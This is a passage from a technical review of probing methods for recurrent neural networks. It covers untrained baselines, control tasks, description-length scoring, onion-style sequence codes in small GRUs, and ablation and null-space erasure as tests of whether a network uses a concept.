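Some researchers argue that their task doesn't need this control. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which probes language models that count letters, says that a probe can't do the task from a word's identity alone and that the probe's single linear layer has little capacity to memorise. The first argument holds only if the test words are new to the probe, since a word always contains the same letters. A linear probe memorised 71% of the random tags on ELMo, which weakens the second argument.

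### When the input already shows the concept

The raw-input baseline from the first section checks whether a network only passes on what its input already shows. *Before the Choice* treats such baselines as part of what a claim about a network means, not just as extra scores.

For a fair comparison, a baseline probe on the raw input must cover enough of that input. Besides the next push from each Sokoban square, Bush and colleagues predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it. They fitted probes to the cell state at that square alone and to the block of nine squares around it, and fitted baseline probes to the same areas of the raw board. The larger area hardly helped the probes on the cell state, but it considerably improved those on the raw board. Comparing only single-square probes would therefore have exaggerated the network's contribution, although even the larger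 baseline probes performed far worse than the probes on the cell state.

Even the larger baseline includes only part of what can affect the cell state. The network's layers repeatedly combine information from neighbouring squares, so the cell state at one square can depend on a box several squares away. Random weights would also spread information across the board. Comparison with the raw-input baseline can't show how much of the improvement came from this mixing rather than from learning to plan, but comparison with a probe on an untrained copy of the network could.

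*The Reservoir Attention Network* (2026) shows that the current input is a weak baseline for concepts about the past. The researchers fed a sequence of independent random inputs to a reservoir, a recurrent network with fixed random weights, and fitted a linear readout of its state to recover earlier inputs. The readout reproduced inputs from about 12 steps back almost perfectly and still reached an R-squared above 0.5 at about 18 steps. A linear readout of the current input alone scored exactly 0 at every delay, because independent inputs contain no information about one another. A researcher who had only this baseline might conclude that the network had learned to remember, even though its recurrent weights were never trained.

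### When random recurrence does the work

Zhang and Bowman tested how much training adds to an LSTM's states. They trained LSTMs on translation, word prediction and other language tasks, and compared them with LSTMs that kept their random starting weights. Their probe had one hidden layer of 1,000 units. It predicted either parts of speech or "supertags", a set of 1,327 labels that describe how a word combines with its neighbours.

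The table compares the bidirectional language model trained on 63 million sentences with the better of two untrained networks, each at its better recurrent layer. The second column shows how much of the labelled data the probe received.

| Concept | Data for the probe | Most frequent tag per word | Untrained LSTM | Trained LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 100% | 89.9% | 93.8% | 96.9% |
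| Part of speech | 10% | 88.6% | 90.6% | 96.1% |
| Part of speech | 1% | 81.8% | 74.5% | 94.8% |
| Supertag | 100% | 71.6% | 85.4% | 93.1% |
| Supertag | 10% | 68.3% | 77.0% | 90.1% |
| Supertag | 1% | 62.3% | 62.0% | 83.9% |

When the probe is trained on all the data, the untrained network is only about 3 points behind the trained one at tagging parts of speech. With 1% of the data, the gap grows to 20 points, and the untrained network does worse than simply giving each word its most frequent tag.

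Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was recognising neighbouring words in the untrained states and memorising which tags go with which combinations. To check this, they trained probes to identify a nearby word from the hidden state, and the untrained LSTMs did better than all the trained ones. An untrained LSTM's hidden states contain fairly detailed information about recent words, and a probe with enough examples can learn to predict tags from it. The trained networks' states contain less of this information, but probes predict tags more accurately from them, so their advantage can't come from memorised neighbours.

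The same study found that parts of speech were easier to read from the first layer than from the second in the untrained networks, as in most of the trained ones. This pattern may therefore come from the architecture, but a researcher who ran a concept sweep only on trained networks could easily credit it to training. Training can also lower a score. When the probe had all the data, networks that had learned to reproduce their input sentence scored below the untrained ones, reaching at most 93.1% for parts of speech.

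An untrained baseline should have the same architecture and initialisation procedure as the trained network, and use the same probe data. *Auditing Finite-Lag Statistics of Recurrent Representations* (2026) reran the original initialisation code because the starting weights had not been saved. During training, the statistic it studied rose from 0.27 to 0.94 in LSTMs but fell from 0.66 to 0.55 in plain recurrent networks. Without the baseline, the value of 0.55 might have looked like a sign of learning.

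In *Analyzing analytical methods*, Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020) compared trained and untrained versions of three networks that process speech. Two were recurrent networks with four GRU layers each, one for matching spoken captions to pictures and the other for transcribing speech. The third was a transformer for transcribing speech. The researchers probed all three for phonemes, the sounds that distinguish words, and scored each probe by the proportion of errors it eliminated compared with always guessing the most common answer. If that guess is wrong 80% of the time and the probe is wrong 40% of the time, the score is 0.5.

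When Chrupała and colleagues probed single time steps, the untrained recurrent networks scored nearly as well as the trained ones, and their scores rose in the higher layers. The untrained transformer's scores stayed flat. They attribute this difference to how the networks are connected. Each layer of a recurrent network mixes the current features with one another and with those from the previous step, and a linear probe can use these combinations even if the weights are random. In a transformer, each step draws on the entire recording from the first layer onwards, so random weights make the local sound hard to separate from the rest.

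They also averaged each layer's states over a whole recording and used the averages to predict which phonemes the recording contained. On this test, the trained and untrained recurrent networks differed clearly from the first recurrent layer onwards, because the untrained networks' random states averaged out to nearly zero. The single-step test alone would have suggested that training had little effect on how these networks represent speech sounds. So even if trained and untrained networks score similarly on one test, another test of the same concept may show a larger effect of learning.

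### When one concept stands in for another

A probe can also succeed by reading a different concept that usually occurs together with the one it is supposed to find. Suppose a network tracks whether the player is in the opponents' base but not whether an opponent is nearby. Opponents spend much of their time in their base, so 1,000 steps of play might look like this:

| | Player in opponents' base | Player elsewhere |
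|---|---|---|
| Opponent nearby | 360 | 40 |
| No opponent nearby | 40 | 560 |

A probe for "opponent nearby" that only reads whether the player is in the base is right in 920 of the 1,000 steps. Comparing it with an untrained network or a control task may not reveal the problem, because the network did learn the feature that the probe reads.

To test for this, we can balance the data by taking 40 steps from each of the four cells. The player's location then no longer predicts whether an opponent is nearby, and the probe is right only half the time. We should also train a new probe on balanced steps, because the original probe could do badly on the balanced test even if the network represents both concepts. It might have put most of its weight on the location because that was easier to read. The smallest cells have only 40 steps, so training the new probe may require data from more games.

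If there is too little data to balance, a conditional test compares only steps that share the same value of the other concept, such as steps outside the base. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* does this for position in its second control, which shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. A probe that reads only the position therefore does equally well on real and shuffled labels. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for one language model and 0.263 for the other.

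Chrupała and colleagues faced a similar problem in the network that matches captions to pictures. Similar pictures tend to have similar captions, so two recordings could have similar hidden states because of what they describe, not because of how they sound. The researchers predicted how similar the phoneme sequences were, first from the similarity of the pictures alone and then from the pictures and hidden states together. If $e_Z$ is the squared error of the first prediction and $e_{X+Z}$ that of the second, the states' own contribution is

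$$R^2_{\text{partial}} = \frac{e_Z - e_{X+Z}}{e_Z}$$

The corrected score is the fraction by which adding the hidden states reduces the error, so a drop from 100 to 80 gives 0.2. In the upper recurrent layers, the states still contributed substantially after this correction.

A companion concept is harder to control for when it nearly determines the target. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports probes for the value of a position, the reward the player can still expect. The researchers think these probes probably count the squares the player will step on, which almost fully determines the value. The count and the value would disagree in very few positions, so a balanced test would have few examples to use.

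Researchers can prevent much of this when they can construct their own examples. Lovering and colleagues generated 2,500 Hex boards for each concept. The boards without the concept match the others statistically, except that the pieces that would form the pattern are placed at random. Abdelwahab and colleagues had a language model write pairs of sentences from a common template, one with the concept and one without. In one pair for ambition, one person aims for a million followers and the other needs the followers to see something. The sentences in such a pair can still differ in words like "million" that a probe could detect instead of the concept, so matched examples reduce the risk but don't remove it. For a recurrent network, the whole input history would need to match, because the state depends on every earlier input.

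### When the label is almost the output

Many recurrent networks compute their output from a weighted sum of the top layer's $h$. If a researcher labels each step with the move the network is about to choose, the output layer is already a perfect linear probe for that label. A probe would score close to 100% even on an untrained network, whose random moves are just as easy to read from its hidden state. Such a score shows only that the network's output depends on its hidden state.

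A concept that sounds more interesting than the next move can still be almost the same thing. For example, "the player will enter the opponents' base soon" may be nearly equivalent to "the next move is forward" when the player stands at the entrance. Researchers can check for this by fitting a second probe to the network's output scores alone. If that probe reaches 88% and the probe on the full hidden state reaches 90%, most of the hidden-state probe's performance can be explained without any concept beyond the next move.

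Another check is to test whether the probe can predict events further ahead. In the Sokoban studies, the label for a square next to the player may depend on the next move, but the labels for most squares depend on moves much later in the game. The 2024 study measured how many steps in advance its probe could predict a push. The probe for a smaller network, with one layer and one update per move, did worse at this than the probe for the standard network, with three layers and three updates per move. Its F1 was also lower, at 60% compared with 84%.

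*Cosine Misleads* (2026) separates the two situations by probing different places in models that answer multiple-choice questions about pictures and feed an internal vector back into themselves. A probe on the hidden state from which the model decodes its answer should do well whenever the model answers correctly. The researchers also probed the fed-back vector to test the claim that it contains the answer. That probe beat a control with random answers by less than 10 points for every model, and they concluded that the vector has no structure specific to the answer.

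### Counting the bits needed to learn a concept

Accuracy measures how well a probe performs after training, but not how much it had to learn. Zhang and Bowman showed the difference by reducing the training data, and Hewitt and Liang showed it by using smaller probes. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) replaced these manual adjustments with a single number, the description length of the labels.

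Suppose a sender and a receiver both have all the hidden states, but only the sender has the labels and must transmit them in as few bits as possible. In the *online code*, the sender divides the labels into blocks and sends the first block without using the hidden states. Both sides then train the same probe on that block, starting from the same random seed. The sender uses the probe's probabilities to encode the second block, and both sides retrain the probe on everything sent so far. They repeat this for each remaining block.

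Let $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$ mark the ends of the blocks, and let $K$ be the number of classes. If $p_{\theta_i}$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels, the total length in bits is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\;\sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}(y_j \mid h_j)$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to encode the first block of labels. The rest is the probe's usual loss on labels it has not yet been trained on. A label takes 1 bit to encode if the probe gives it a probability of 1/2, and about 0.1 bits if the probe gives it 0.93.

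Suppose we send 1,000 labels for each of two yes-or-no concepts:

| Labels | Easy concept, bits per label | Bits | Memorised concept, bits per label | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1.0 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 0.3 | 30 | 0.9 | 90 |
| 201–400 | 0.2 | 40 | 0.7 | 140 |
| 401–1,000 | 0.1 | 60 | 0.4 | 240 |
| Total | | 230 | | 570 |

Both probes might be equally accurate after training on all 1,000 labels. But the second concept needs more than twice as many bits because its probe was still learning case by case after the first had found a simple rule. For recurrent networks, each block should contain whole episodes, for the same reason that a test set should.

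Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo with a probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. They compared ELMo's initial word vectors with its two LSTM layers (lengths are in thousands of bits):

| States | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Length, real tags | Length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
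| Second layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe is more accurate for random tags than for real ones, because a word alone determines its random tag, whereas the real tag of a word like "walk" depends on the sentence. Judged by accuracy, the vectors would therefore seem to represent the random tags better. Comparing description lengths gives the correct result, because the probe has to learn the random tags one word at a time, which takes many more bits. Voita and Titov tried ten sizes and designs of probe. The comparison by accuracy was wrong for eight of them and the comparison by description length for none.

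Description length also ranks the layers more consistently. With some random seeds the second layer gave higher accuracy than the first, but its code was always longer. So description length favours the first layer, while Hewitt and Liang's selectivity favours the second. Description length measures how easily a probe learns the tags. The first layer makes this easier, perhaps partly because it makes the words easy to recognise, which lowers its selectivity.

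Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a version whose LSTM weights were random. On parts of speech, probes on the first layer reached 97.8% accuracy for the trained network and 95.7% for the random one. The code lengths were 192,000 and 294,000 bits, so the random network's code was 53% longer. With word vectors alone, the code took 462,000 bits. The random network therefore achieved 62% of the trained network's reduction from that length (168,000 of 270,000 bits). For labelling phrases, such as noun phrases, it achieved only 12%. This share depends heavily on the concept, so a sweep needs a random baseline for each one.

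A short description length doesn't rule out the other false positives. If the screen shows the flag status, the label is the network's next move, or the concept is correlated with one that is easy to read, a probe will learn the label from few examples and the code will be very short. Like the bound on mutual information, the length also depends on the probe's confidence. In *Cosine Misleads*, one probe chose the right answer 66% of the time, with chance at about 25%, but its loss was 1.31 nats per question, while the entropy of the answers was 1.27. Encoding the answers with that probe would take more bits than encoding them from their overall frequencies.

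### How strong should a probe be?

Some researchers want the strongest possible probe. They argue that a network may store useful properties in a non-linear form or, as Pimentel and colleagues do, that a weak probe underestimates the information in a state. Others want weak probes, because a strong probe can itself learn the concept, and they would then wrongly credit the network with it. Hewitt and Liang compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

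Stating what we want to learn from the probe resolves much of this dispute. A strong probe is the right choice for testing whether the hidden state still holds any information about a concept, such as a flag that left the screen a minute ago. A linear probe is the right choice for testing whether the next layer could read the concept with a weighted sum. Selectivity and description length measure how much the probe had to learn, but only a comparison with an untrained network shows what the network's training added.

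Choosing between a linear and a non-linear probe can be hard. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to find the word that each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. After they tuned both probes for selectivity, the non-linear probe was right 92.8% of the time and the bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, 91.0%. They concluded that ELMo stores some information about sentence structure in a form that the bilinear probe can't extract. But the non-linear probe's selectivity was only 3.0, compared with 7.9 for the bilinear probe, so part of its advantage may come from memorisation.

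Running both a linear and a non-linear probe helps to show whether a conclusion depends on the choice of probe. *Refit the Probe* did this for networks trained in two different ways. A probe with one hidden layer did slightly better than the linear probe where the linear probe succeeded (96.9% compared with 96.1% in one transformer layer), and generally did worse where the linear probe did poorly (52.5% compared with 56.0%). The contrast between the two kinds of network therefore did not arise only from using linear probes. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) used a non-linear probe on language models but also ran control tasks. In all five of its tasks, the probe scored much lower on random labels than on real ones.

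## When does a probe fail although the concept is there?

A probe can score badly because the hidden state lacks the concept or because the probe can't extract it. The network's behaviour sometimes shows which explanation is right. Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained GRUs to read up to nine random symbols and then repeat them in order. After the last symbol, the network has only its hidden state to work from, so if it repeats the sequence correctly, it must have stored all of it there. GRUs with 64 units repeated 97% of new sequences correctly, but linear probes recovered only 1% from the hidden states.

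### A code that uses size instead of direction

The small GRUs appear to mark a symbol's position by size. Each symbol, or token, contributes the same vector to the state wherever it occurs, but the network scales the vector down at each later position. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next. They illustrate it with a toy model in which each token counts 0.4 times as much as the one before:

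$$h = x_1 + 0.4\,x_2 + 0.4^2\,x_3 + \dots$$

Suppose there are only two tokens, a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1). The four possible two-token sequences produce these states:

| Sequence | State | First entry minus second |
|---|---|---|
| aa | (1.4, 0) | 1.4 |
| ab | (1, 0.4) | 0.6 |
| ba | (0.4, 1) | −0.6 |
| bb | (0, 1.4) | −1.4 |

To repeat "ab", the model outputs a, the token with the larger entry. It then receives a as input and subtracts a's vector, which leaves (0, 0.4). Now b has the larger entry, so the model outputs b. The same procedure works for longer sequences because the later tokens can't outweigh the current one, since 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 and so on add up to less than 0.67.

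A linear probe can recover the first token by checking whether the difference in the last column is above zero, but it can't recover the second. Each state's entries add up to 1.4, so all four states lie on one line, which a linear probe can split at only one point. In order along the line, the second tokens are a, b, a, b. The best split classifies three of the four states correctly, and logistic regression, which splits at zero, classifies only two correctly.

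The second token has no linear subspace of its own either. Changing the first token from a to b moves the state by (−1, 1), and making the same change to the second moves it in the same direction, by (−0.4, 0.4). Any linear projection that changes with the second token therefore changes even more with the first.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes representing features linearly from making them linearly accessible. The toy state represents its tokens linearly, because it is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, but a linear probe still can't recover the second token.

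### Testing for the onion code

Csordás and colleagues first looked for a separate linear subspace for each position by learning a rotation of the hidden state that assigned each dimension to at most one position. They then copied the values of the dimensions for some positions from one sequence's state into another's and checked whether the frozen GRU produced the corresponding mixture of the two sequences. They also tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens.

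Both approaches failed on the smallest networks, so the researchers examined the gates. A GRU with 1,024 units shuts the gates of different units sharply at different positions, which reserves some units for each position. In a GRU with 64 units, all the gates close gradually and together, so each new token enters with less weight. This suggested a third intervention, which learns a vector for each token and a scale $s_j$ for each position $j$:

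$$h' = h + s_j \odot (x_{\text{new}} - x_{\text{old}})$$

In the toy example, changing "ab" to "aa" means adding 0.4 × (1, −1) to (1, 0.4), which gives (1.4, 0). The table shows how often each intervention made the real GRUs output exactly the intended sequence:

| Units | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Onion intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
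| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

When the researchers fixed the parameters that fit the scale to the position, the onion intervention reached only 21%. But the intervention also works on the large networks, which have linear subspaces, so its success alone isn't enough to show that a network uses an onion code. Csordás and colleagues suspect that it works there because all the networks' gates close in sequence, which a learned scale can approximate. The evidence for an onion code in the small networks is that this intervention works on them and the linear ones don't.

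Probes on the final hidden state show a similar pattern:

| Units | Linear probe | Non-linear probe | Onion probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1% | 2% | 92% |
| 64 | 1% | 4% | 97% |
| 128 | 31% | 55% | 100% |
| 256 | 89% | 98% | 100% |
| 512 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,024 | 99% | 100% | 100% |

These scores must be for whole sequences, because guessing a single token out of 30 would be right about 3% of the time. A score of 1% therefore doesn't mean that a linear probe can't read the first token, as it can in the toy model. A sweep that treated the token at each position as a separate concept might find some of these concepts even in the small networks.

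At 256 units, the linear probe recovers 89% of the sequences, but swapping a single position's subspace works only 18% of the time. The network seems to store overlapping pairs of tokens, so a probe can read a token that we can't replace without also changing the pairs it forms with its neighbours.

The non-linear probe, which predicts all the tokens at once, does barely better than the linear one on the smallest GRUs. The onion probe succeeds because it reads the dominant token, subtracts that token's scaled vector and repeats. Csordás and colleagues write that a decoder without this kind of feedback can't read the code. This claim is too strong, because the onion probe's only input is the hidden state, and an ordinary neural network with enough layers could carry out the same steps.

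The researchers also checked that the linear probe can work on such small states. They trained GRUs of the same sizes that did not receive their own outputs while repeating the sequence, and so could not peel off one token at a time. With 64 units, these networks repeated the sequences perfectly, and linear probes recovered 89% of them. The 1% score on the ordinary 64-unit GRU is therefore due to how that network encodes the sequence, not to a general weakness of the probe.

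This comparison also shows that a shortage of units doesn't force a network to use the onion code, though it may favour it. Csordás and colleagues argue that the onion code develops because a linear code would have to distinguish about 300 directions, one for each token at each position, whereas an onion code needs only 30. But the 64-unit GRUs without feedback learned a largely linear code, and according to *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, linearly accessible features can outnumber the units exponentially.

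Csordás and colleagues suspect that LSTMs can learn the same code but did not test them. The code suits a task that needs the tokens in a fixed order, and the researchers say it is unclear whether it helps in more complex tasks. In their survey of linear representations, Lee and colleagues list the result as a counterexample to the claim that all features are linear directions, though it doesn't contradict the weaker claim that some are.

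### When the correct states are known

In *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023) tested how often linear probes fail in networks that learned regular languages. A finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads each symbol, can recognise any such language. For example, recognising strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s takes four states, which track whether each count so far is odd or even. The automaton's state therefore provides an exact label for every step.

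The researchers trained 1,416 networks, including simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs, on 59 languages with automata of up to 12 states. They kept the 1,350 that classified at least 80% of test strings correctly. For each network, they collected about 10,000 hidden states and tried to predict the automaton's state from them, using two classifiers with linear boundaries.

Logistic regression separated all the automaton's states perfectly in 1,235 networks (91%). Linear discriminant analysis, which assumes that every class has the same spread, did so in 1,003 (74%). So in at least 232 networks, linear discriminant analysis failed to separate states that a linear boundary could separate. Fitting the same kind of probe another way is an easy check before concluding that a network lacks the concept.

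The failures of logistic regression are harder to interpret. Some of these networks made mistakes on the language, so they may never have learned the automaton. The classifiers' scores also seem to come from the same hidden states used to fit them, so the scores show that those states are separable, but not that the same boundary would work on new strings.

To study networks that start close to a known solution, Muškardin and colleagues also built some directly from the automata. Each unit stood for one combination of a state and an input symbol, and the weights drove every activation close to 1 or −1. They then added noise to the weights and retrained the networks. Logistic regression separated the states perfectly in 92 of the 95 networks that reached 100% accuracy. A researcher can use a network built like this to test a probing pipeline, because the correct answer is known. If the pipeline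 misses the states there, its low scores on other networks are weak evidence that those networks lack the concept.

The researchers also tried to find the states without labels, using k-means to group similar hidden states into a chosen number of clusters. With as many clusters as automaton states, they got a perfect match in only 49 of the 1,350 networks. With eight times as many clusters, they got one in 783 networks (58%).

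The likely reason is that the networks use several groups of hidden states for one automaton state. The constructed networks, for example, have a separate group for each transition into a state. A linear probe trained on labels can assign all these groups to the same class, but k-means has to merge groups without labels that show which belong together.

Adding more clusters is a risky solution. Mean shift, another method, matched the automaton perfectly in 1,331 networks at its finest setting, but it sometimes split about 2,500 hidden states into more than 1,400 clusters. A cluster with only one or two members is nearly always pure, so a perfect match with that many clusters is little evidence that the network has discrete states.

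### Reading the wrong state or time step

A probe on $h$ can miss a concept that an LSTM keeps in $c$ behind a closed output gate, as the bracket example in the first section showed. Fitting the same probe to $h$, to $c$ and to both together, in every layer, tests for this. If the probe does well on $c$ but poorly on $h$, scoring $h$ separately at each step can confirm the explanation, because the concept should become readable when the output gate opens. If the concept is absent, all these scores should stay at the baseline.

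Timing can cause a similar failure. Suppose an event lasts one step and the network encodes it two steps later. A probe trained on the hidden state at the step of the event fails, but one trained on the state two steps later could be perfect. We can detect this by training a probe at each of a range of offsets. If the concept is delayed, the score peaks at some offset, whereas if it is absent, the score stays at the baseline throughout. The problem is worst for brief events, which may be over before the network encodes them.

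Even the strongest probe can fail if the code for a concept changes over time. In the earlier example of a two-unit state that turns by 90 degrees at every step, a separate probe for each step is always right. But when all four steps are combined, the true and false cases occupy the same four points, so no probe can do better than chance without knowing the step. Fitting a probe at each step shows whether the concept is there, and a temporal generalisation matrix shows how its code changes.

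*Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (2026) analyses representations in which the part that encodes a speech sound is largest for the first sound in a word and shrinks with position, as in an onion code. This part also rotates, so the code resembles a spiral. A method that assumes an onion code works about as well as one that assumes a spiral for the first few positions, then gets much worse from the fourth, so scores from short sequences alone would not have shown the difference.

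### Too few true cases

A rare concept can leave a probe with too little to learn from, as the snow probe on the river-flow network showed. A small test set also makes the score unreliable. With 10 independent true cases and many false ones, the AUROC of a probe that knows nothing has a standard error of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{12 \times 10}} \approx 0.09$$

With few true cases, chance alone can produce scores from about 0.32 to 0.68, so a measured AUROC of 0.60 is almost no evidence for or against the concept being there. With 1,000 true cases, the range shrinks to about 0.48 to 0.52.

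To check whether more data would help, we can refit the probe with increasing numbers of cases where the concept is true and plot its score on held-out episodes. If the score is still rising when we have used all the data, the test is inconclusive. A curve that stays flat at the baseline is better evidence that the concept is absent, especially if the probe can detect a planted signal. To plant one, we add a small fixed vector to copies of the hidden states wherever the concept is true, then refit the probe with the same number of these cases. If the probe can't detect this signal, its original low score doesn't show that the concept is missing.

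### When the network draws different distinctions

A network may track a concept that is close to a human one but has a different boundary. *Representing Formal Languages* (2019) describes a recurrent network trained on a language whose automaton has six states. The network merged two of them into one. A probe for either state alone would do badly because the network barely distinguishes the two, but a probe for "one of these two states" could do well.

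If a probe mostly confuses two classes with each other, we can merge them and test again on new episodes. A good score on the merged class means that the network has the broader concept but lacks the distinction between the two classes, so the original low score was partly correct.

The network's categories can also be narrower than ours. It might have one code for a teammate in view and another for a teammate known only from memory, and a single linear probe for "teammate nearby" may not fit both. Training a separate probe for each situation would show this. If a concept has an arbitrary cut-off, such as "within five metres", we can vary the cut-off or probe the distance itself. We then need to test the final definition on fresh data.

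### What a stronger probe costs

Several of these checks make the probe more powerful or give it more information, so they find more concepts but provide less evidence about which ones are easy to read from the network's hidden states. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) illustrates this problem using mappings between a network's activations and the variables it supposedly computes. The study tests these mappings by changing the variables' values and observing the output.

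The non-linear mappings achieved nearly perfect results throughout training, whereas the linear ones followed the network's own performance more closely. A near-perfect non-linear result therefore reveals little about what the network has learned. But even the linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the network, which suggests that they had partly learned the task themselves. According to the paper, it is intuitive to favour the linear account here, but there is no formal justification for doing so.

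The onion probe scores 97% on the 64-unit GRU, so nearly the whole sequence is in the state. The linear probe scores 1%, so a single weighted sum per token isn't enough to read it. But the GRU can read the sequence one token at a time. The fifth token is hard to read from the final state, but becomes easy once the network has output the first four and subtracted them.

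## Does the network use the concept that a probe finds?

A probe can score highly on a concept that the network doesn't use. To test for use, researchers can switch off units, erase the direction that the probe found, or push the hidden state along that direction, and then check whether the network's behaviour changes as it should if the network uses the concept. Some of the strongest evidence of use in a recurrent network comes from Bush and colleagues, who studied a network that plays Sokoban. When they pushed its state along a probe's direction, the network took a different route through a level.

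### Concepts that the task does not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) ran the experiment mentioned in the first section, in which probes found grammatical properties that the task didn't need. The task was to decide whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. From 392,702 training pairs, they kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs are in the past tense, so that tense couldn't help with the answer. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on an equally large sample of the full collection, where tense varies. They repeated this with pairs that have only singular subjects and with pairs that have only singular objects.

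These are the probe's accuracies on the last hidden state of a bidirectional LSTM, where guessing gets 50%:

| Property | Varied in training | Constant in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 80.4% | 78.4% |
| Number of the subject | 81.5% | 78.9% |
| Number of the object | 72.7% | 72.8% |

The networks encoded the property almost equally well whether or not the property varied in their training data. The probe was non-linear, with one hidden layer of 200 units, but it couldn't succeed by memorising words, because different words carried the property in its training and test sets.

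Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors and trained on the full collection, the probe's accuracy for tense fell from 74.6% to 63.0%. With random word vectors and the smaller training sets, holding tense constant still made little difference. The probe scored 63.9% when tense varied and 62.9% when it didn't.

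They also designed an artificial task in which the network only had to compare the first letters of two strings. They inserted the letter "c" at random into half the strings, which didn't affect the answer. A probe could still tell well above chance whether a string contained a "c". Smaller LSTMs retained less of this information but did the main task equally well, so spare capacity may be one reason networks keep information they don't need.

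These experiments show that the networks didn't need the property for their task. They don't quite show that the output doesn't depend on it, because the researchers didn't test whether changing the property in the hidden state would change the output.

### Switching off units

In an ablation, the researcher sets one or more units to zero, or to their average value, and measures how much worse the network performs. The average is often safer. If a unit normally stays near 0.9, setting it to zero may disrupt the network simply because that value is unusual.

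In an LSTM, ablating the hidden state $h$ has a different effect from ablating the cell state $c$. Setting an entry of $h$ to zero at one step hides its value from the next layer and from the gates at the next step, but the cell state keeps the value, so it can reappear in $h$ one step later. Setting the entry of $c$ to zero deletes the stored value, although the network can store it again if the concept is still present in the input. The researcher has to repeat the ablation at every step to keep a unit out of the calculation.

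If performance drops, the network depends on that unit for those inputs, but not necessarily on the concept we associate with the unit. A unit that tracks the flag may also track how much time is left. The evidence that the network uses the concept is stronger if performance drops only on inputs that require it, as with the plural unit in the language model discussed earlier. If performance doesn't drop, the network may have a second copy of the information, or the test inputs may not have required it.

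### Erasing a direction

A linear probe may find a concept that is spread over hundreds of units, and switching them all off would destroy everything else they carry. Erasure removes only the part of the state that the probe reads. For a probe with weights $w$, the new state is

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

This is a projection onto the null space of the probe, which is the set of states where its weighted sum is zero. The two-unit probe used earlier has $w = (2, -1)$. For the state (0.8, −0.3), the weighted sum is 1.9 and $\lVert w \rVert^2$ is 5, so we subtract 0.38 × (2, −1) and get (0.04, 0.08). The weighted sum is now 0, and the same is true of every other state after erasure, so the probe always gives the same answer. For a concept with several classes, we put the probe's weight vectors in the rows of a matrix $W$ and remove them together (assuming that none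 is a combination of the others):

$$h' = h - W^\top (W W^\top)^{-1} W h$$

Erasing one probe's direction may not remove the concept, because a new probe may still find it along another direction. Iterative null-space projection therefore fits a probe, erases its direction from the hidden states, and repeats both steps until a new probe does no better than chance. Elazar and colleagues used this procedure in a test they call amnesic probing. If the network does worse at its own task after the erasure, they conclude that it was using the concept.

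A network that does equally well after the erasure doesn't need the linearly readable information at that site. It may still use the concept in a non-linear form or read it from another layer. A recurrent network may also recompute the concept from the next input, so erasure, like ablation, has to continue across time steps.

### When erasure damages something else

In amnesic probing, a network's performance can drop even if it never used the erased concept, which makes the drop harder to interpret. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) show in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe's direction often includes features that merely correlate with the concept, so erasing the direction damages those features too.

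A probe for a concept can use other features even if the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. Suppose the first entry of a two-unit state determines the network's output and the second encodes a concept that the network does not use. The second entry is always positive when the concept is true and negative when it is false. In the cases closest to the boundary, the two entries happen to be equal, giving the states (1, 1) and (−1, −1). A probe that uses only the second entry leaves a gap of 2 between these states, while a probe that weights both equally leaves a gap of 2.83. A fitting method that maximizes the gap will therefore use the first entry as well, as long as the other cases are far enough from the boundary. According to Kumar and colleagues, logistic regression approaches the same solution if it is trained for long enough on separable data, under some mild conditions.

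Now suppose the fitted probe has weights (1, 2) and we erase its direction from two states in which the first entry is 1:

| Concept | State before | State after |
|---|---|---|
| True | (1, 3) | (−0.4, 0.2) |
| False | (1, −3) | (2, −1) |

Before the erasure, the network gave the same output for both states. Afterwards, the first entry has a different sign in each state, so the erasure, which was meant to remove the concept, has made the output depend on it.

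Kumar and colleagues tested iterative null-space projection on text classifiers that could not have learned to use the concept, because every training example had the same value for it. One classifier's task was to detect contradictions between sentences, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". Removing the concept should not have affected this classifier's accuracy, but accuracy fell to chance at every level of correlation they tested between the concept and the task, except zero. In two tests on tweets, accuracy fell below 60% whenever the concept and the task were correlated. On artificial text, it eventually fell to 50% even without a correlation, though it fell faster when the correlation was stronger. A researcher using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that all these classifiers used the concept.

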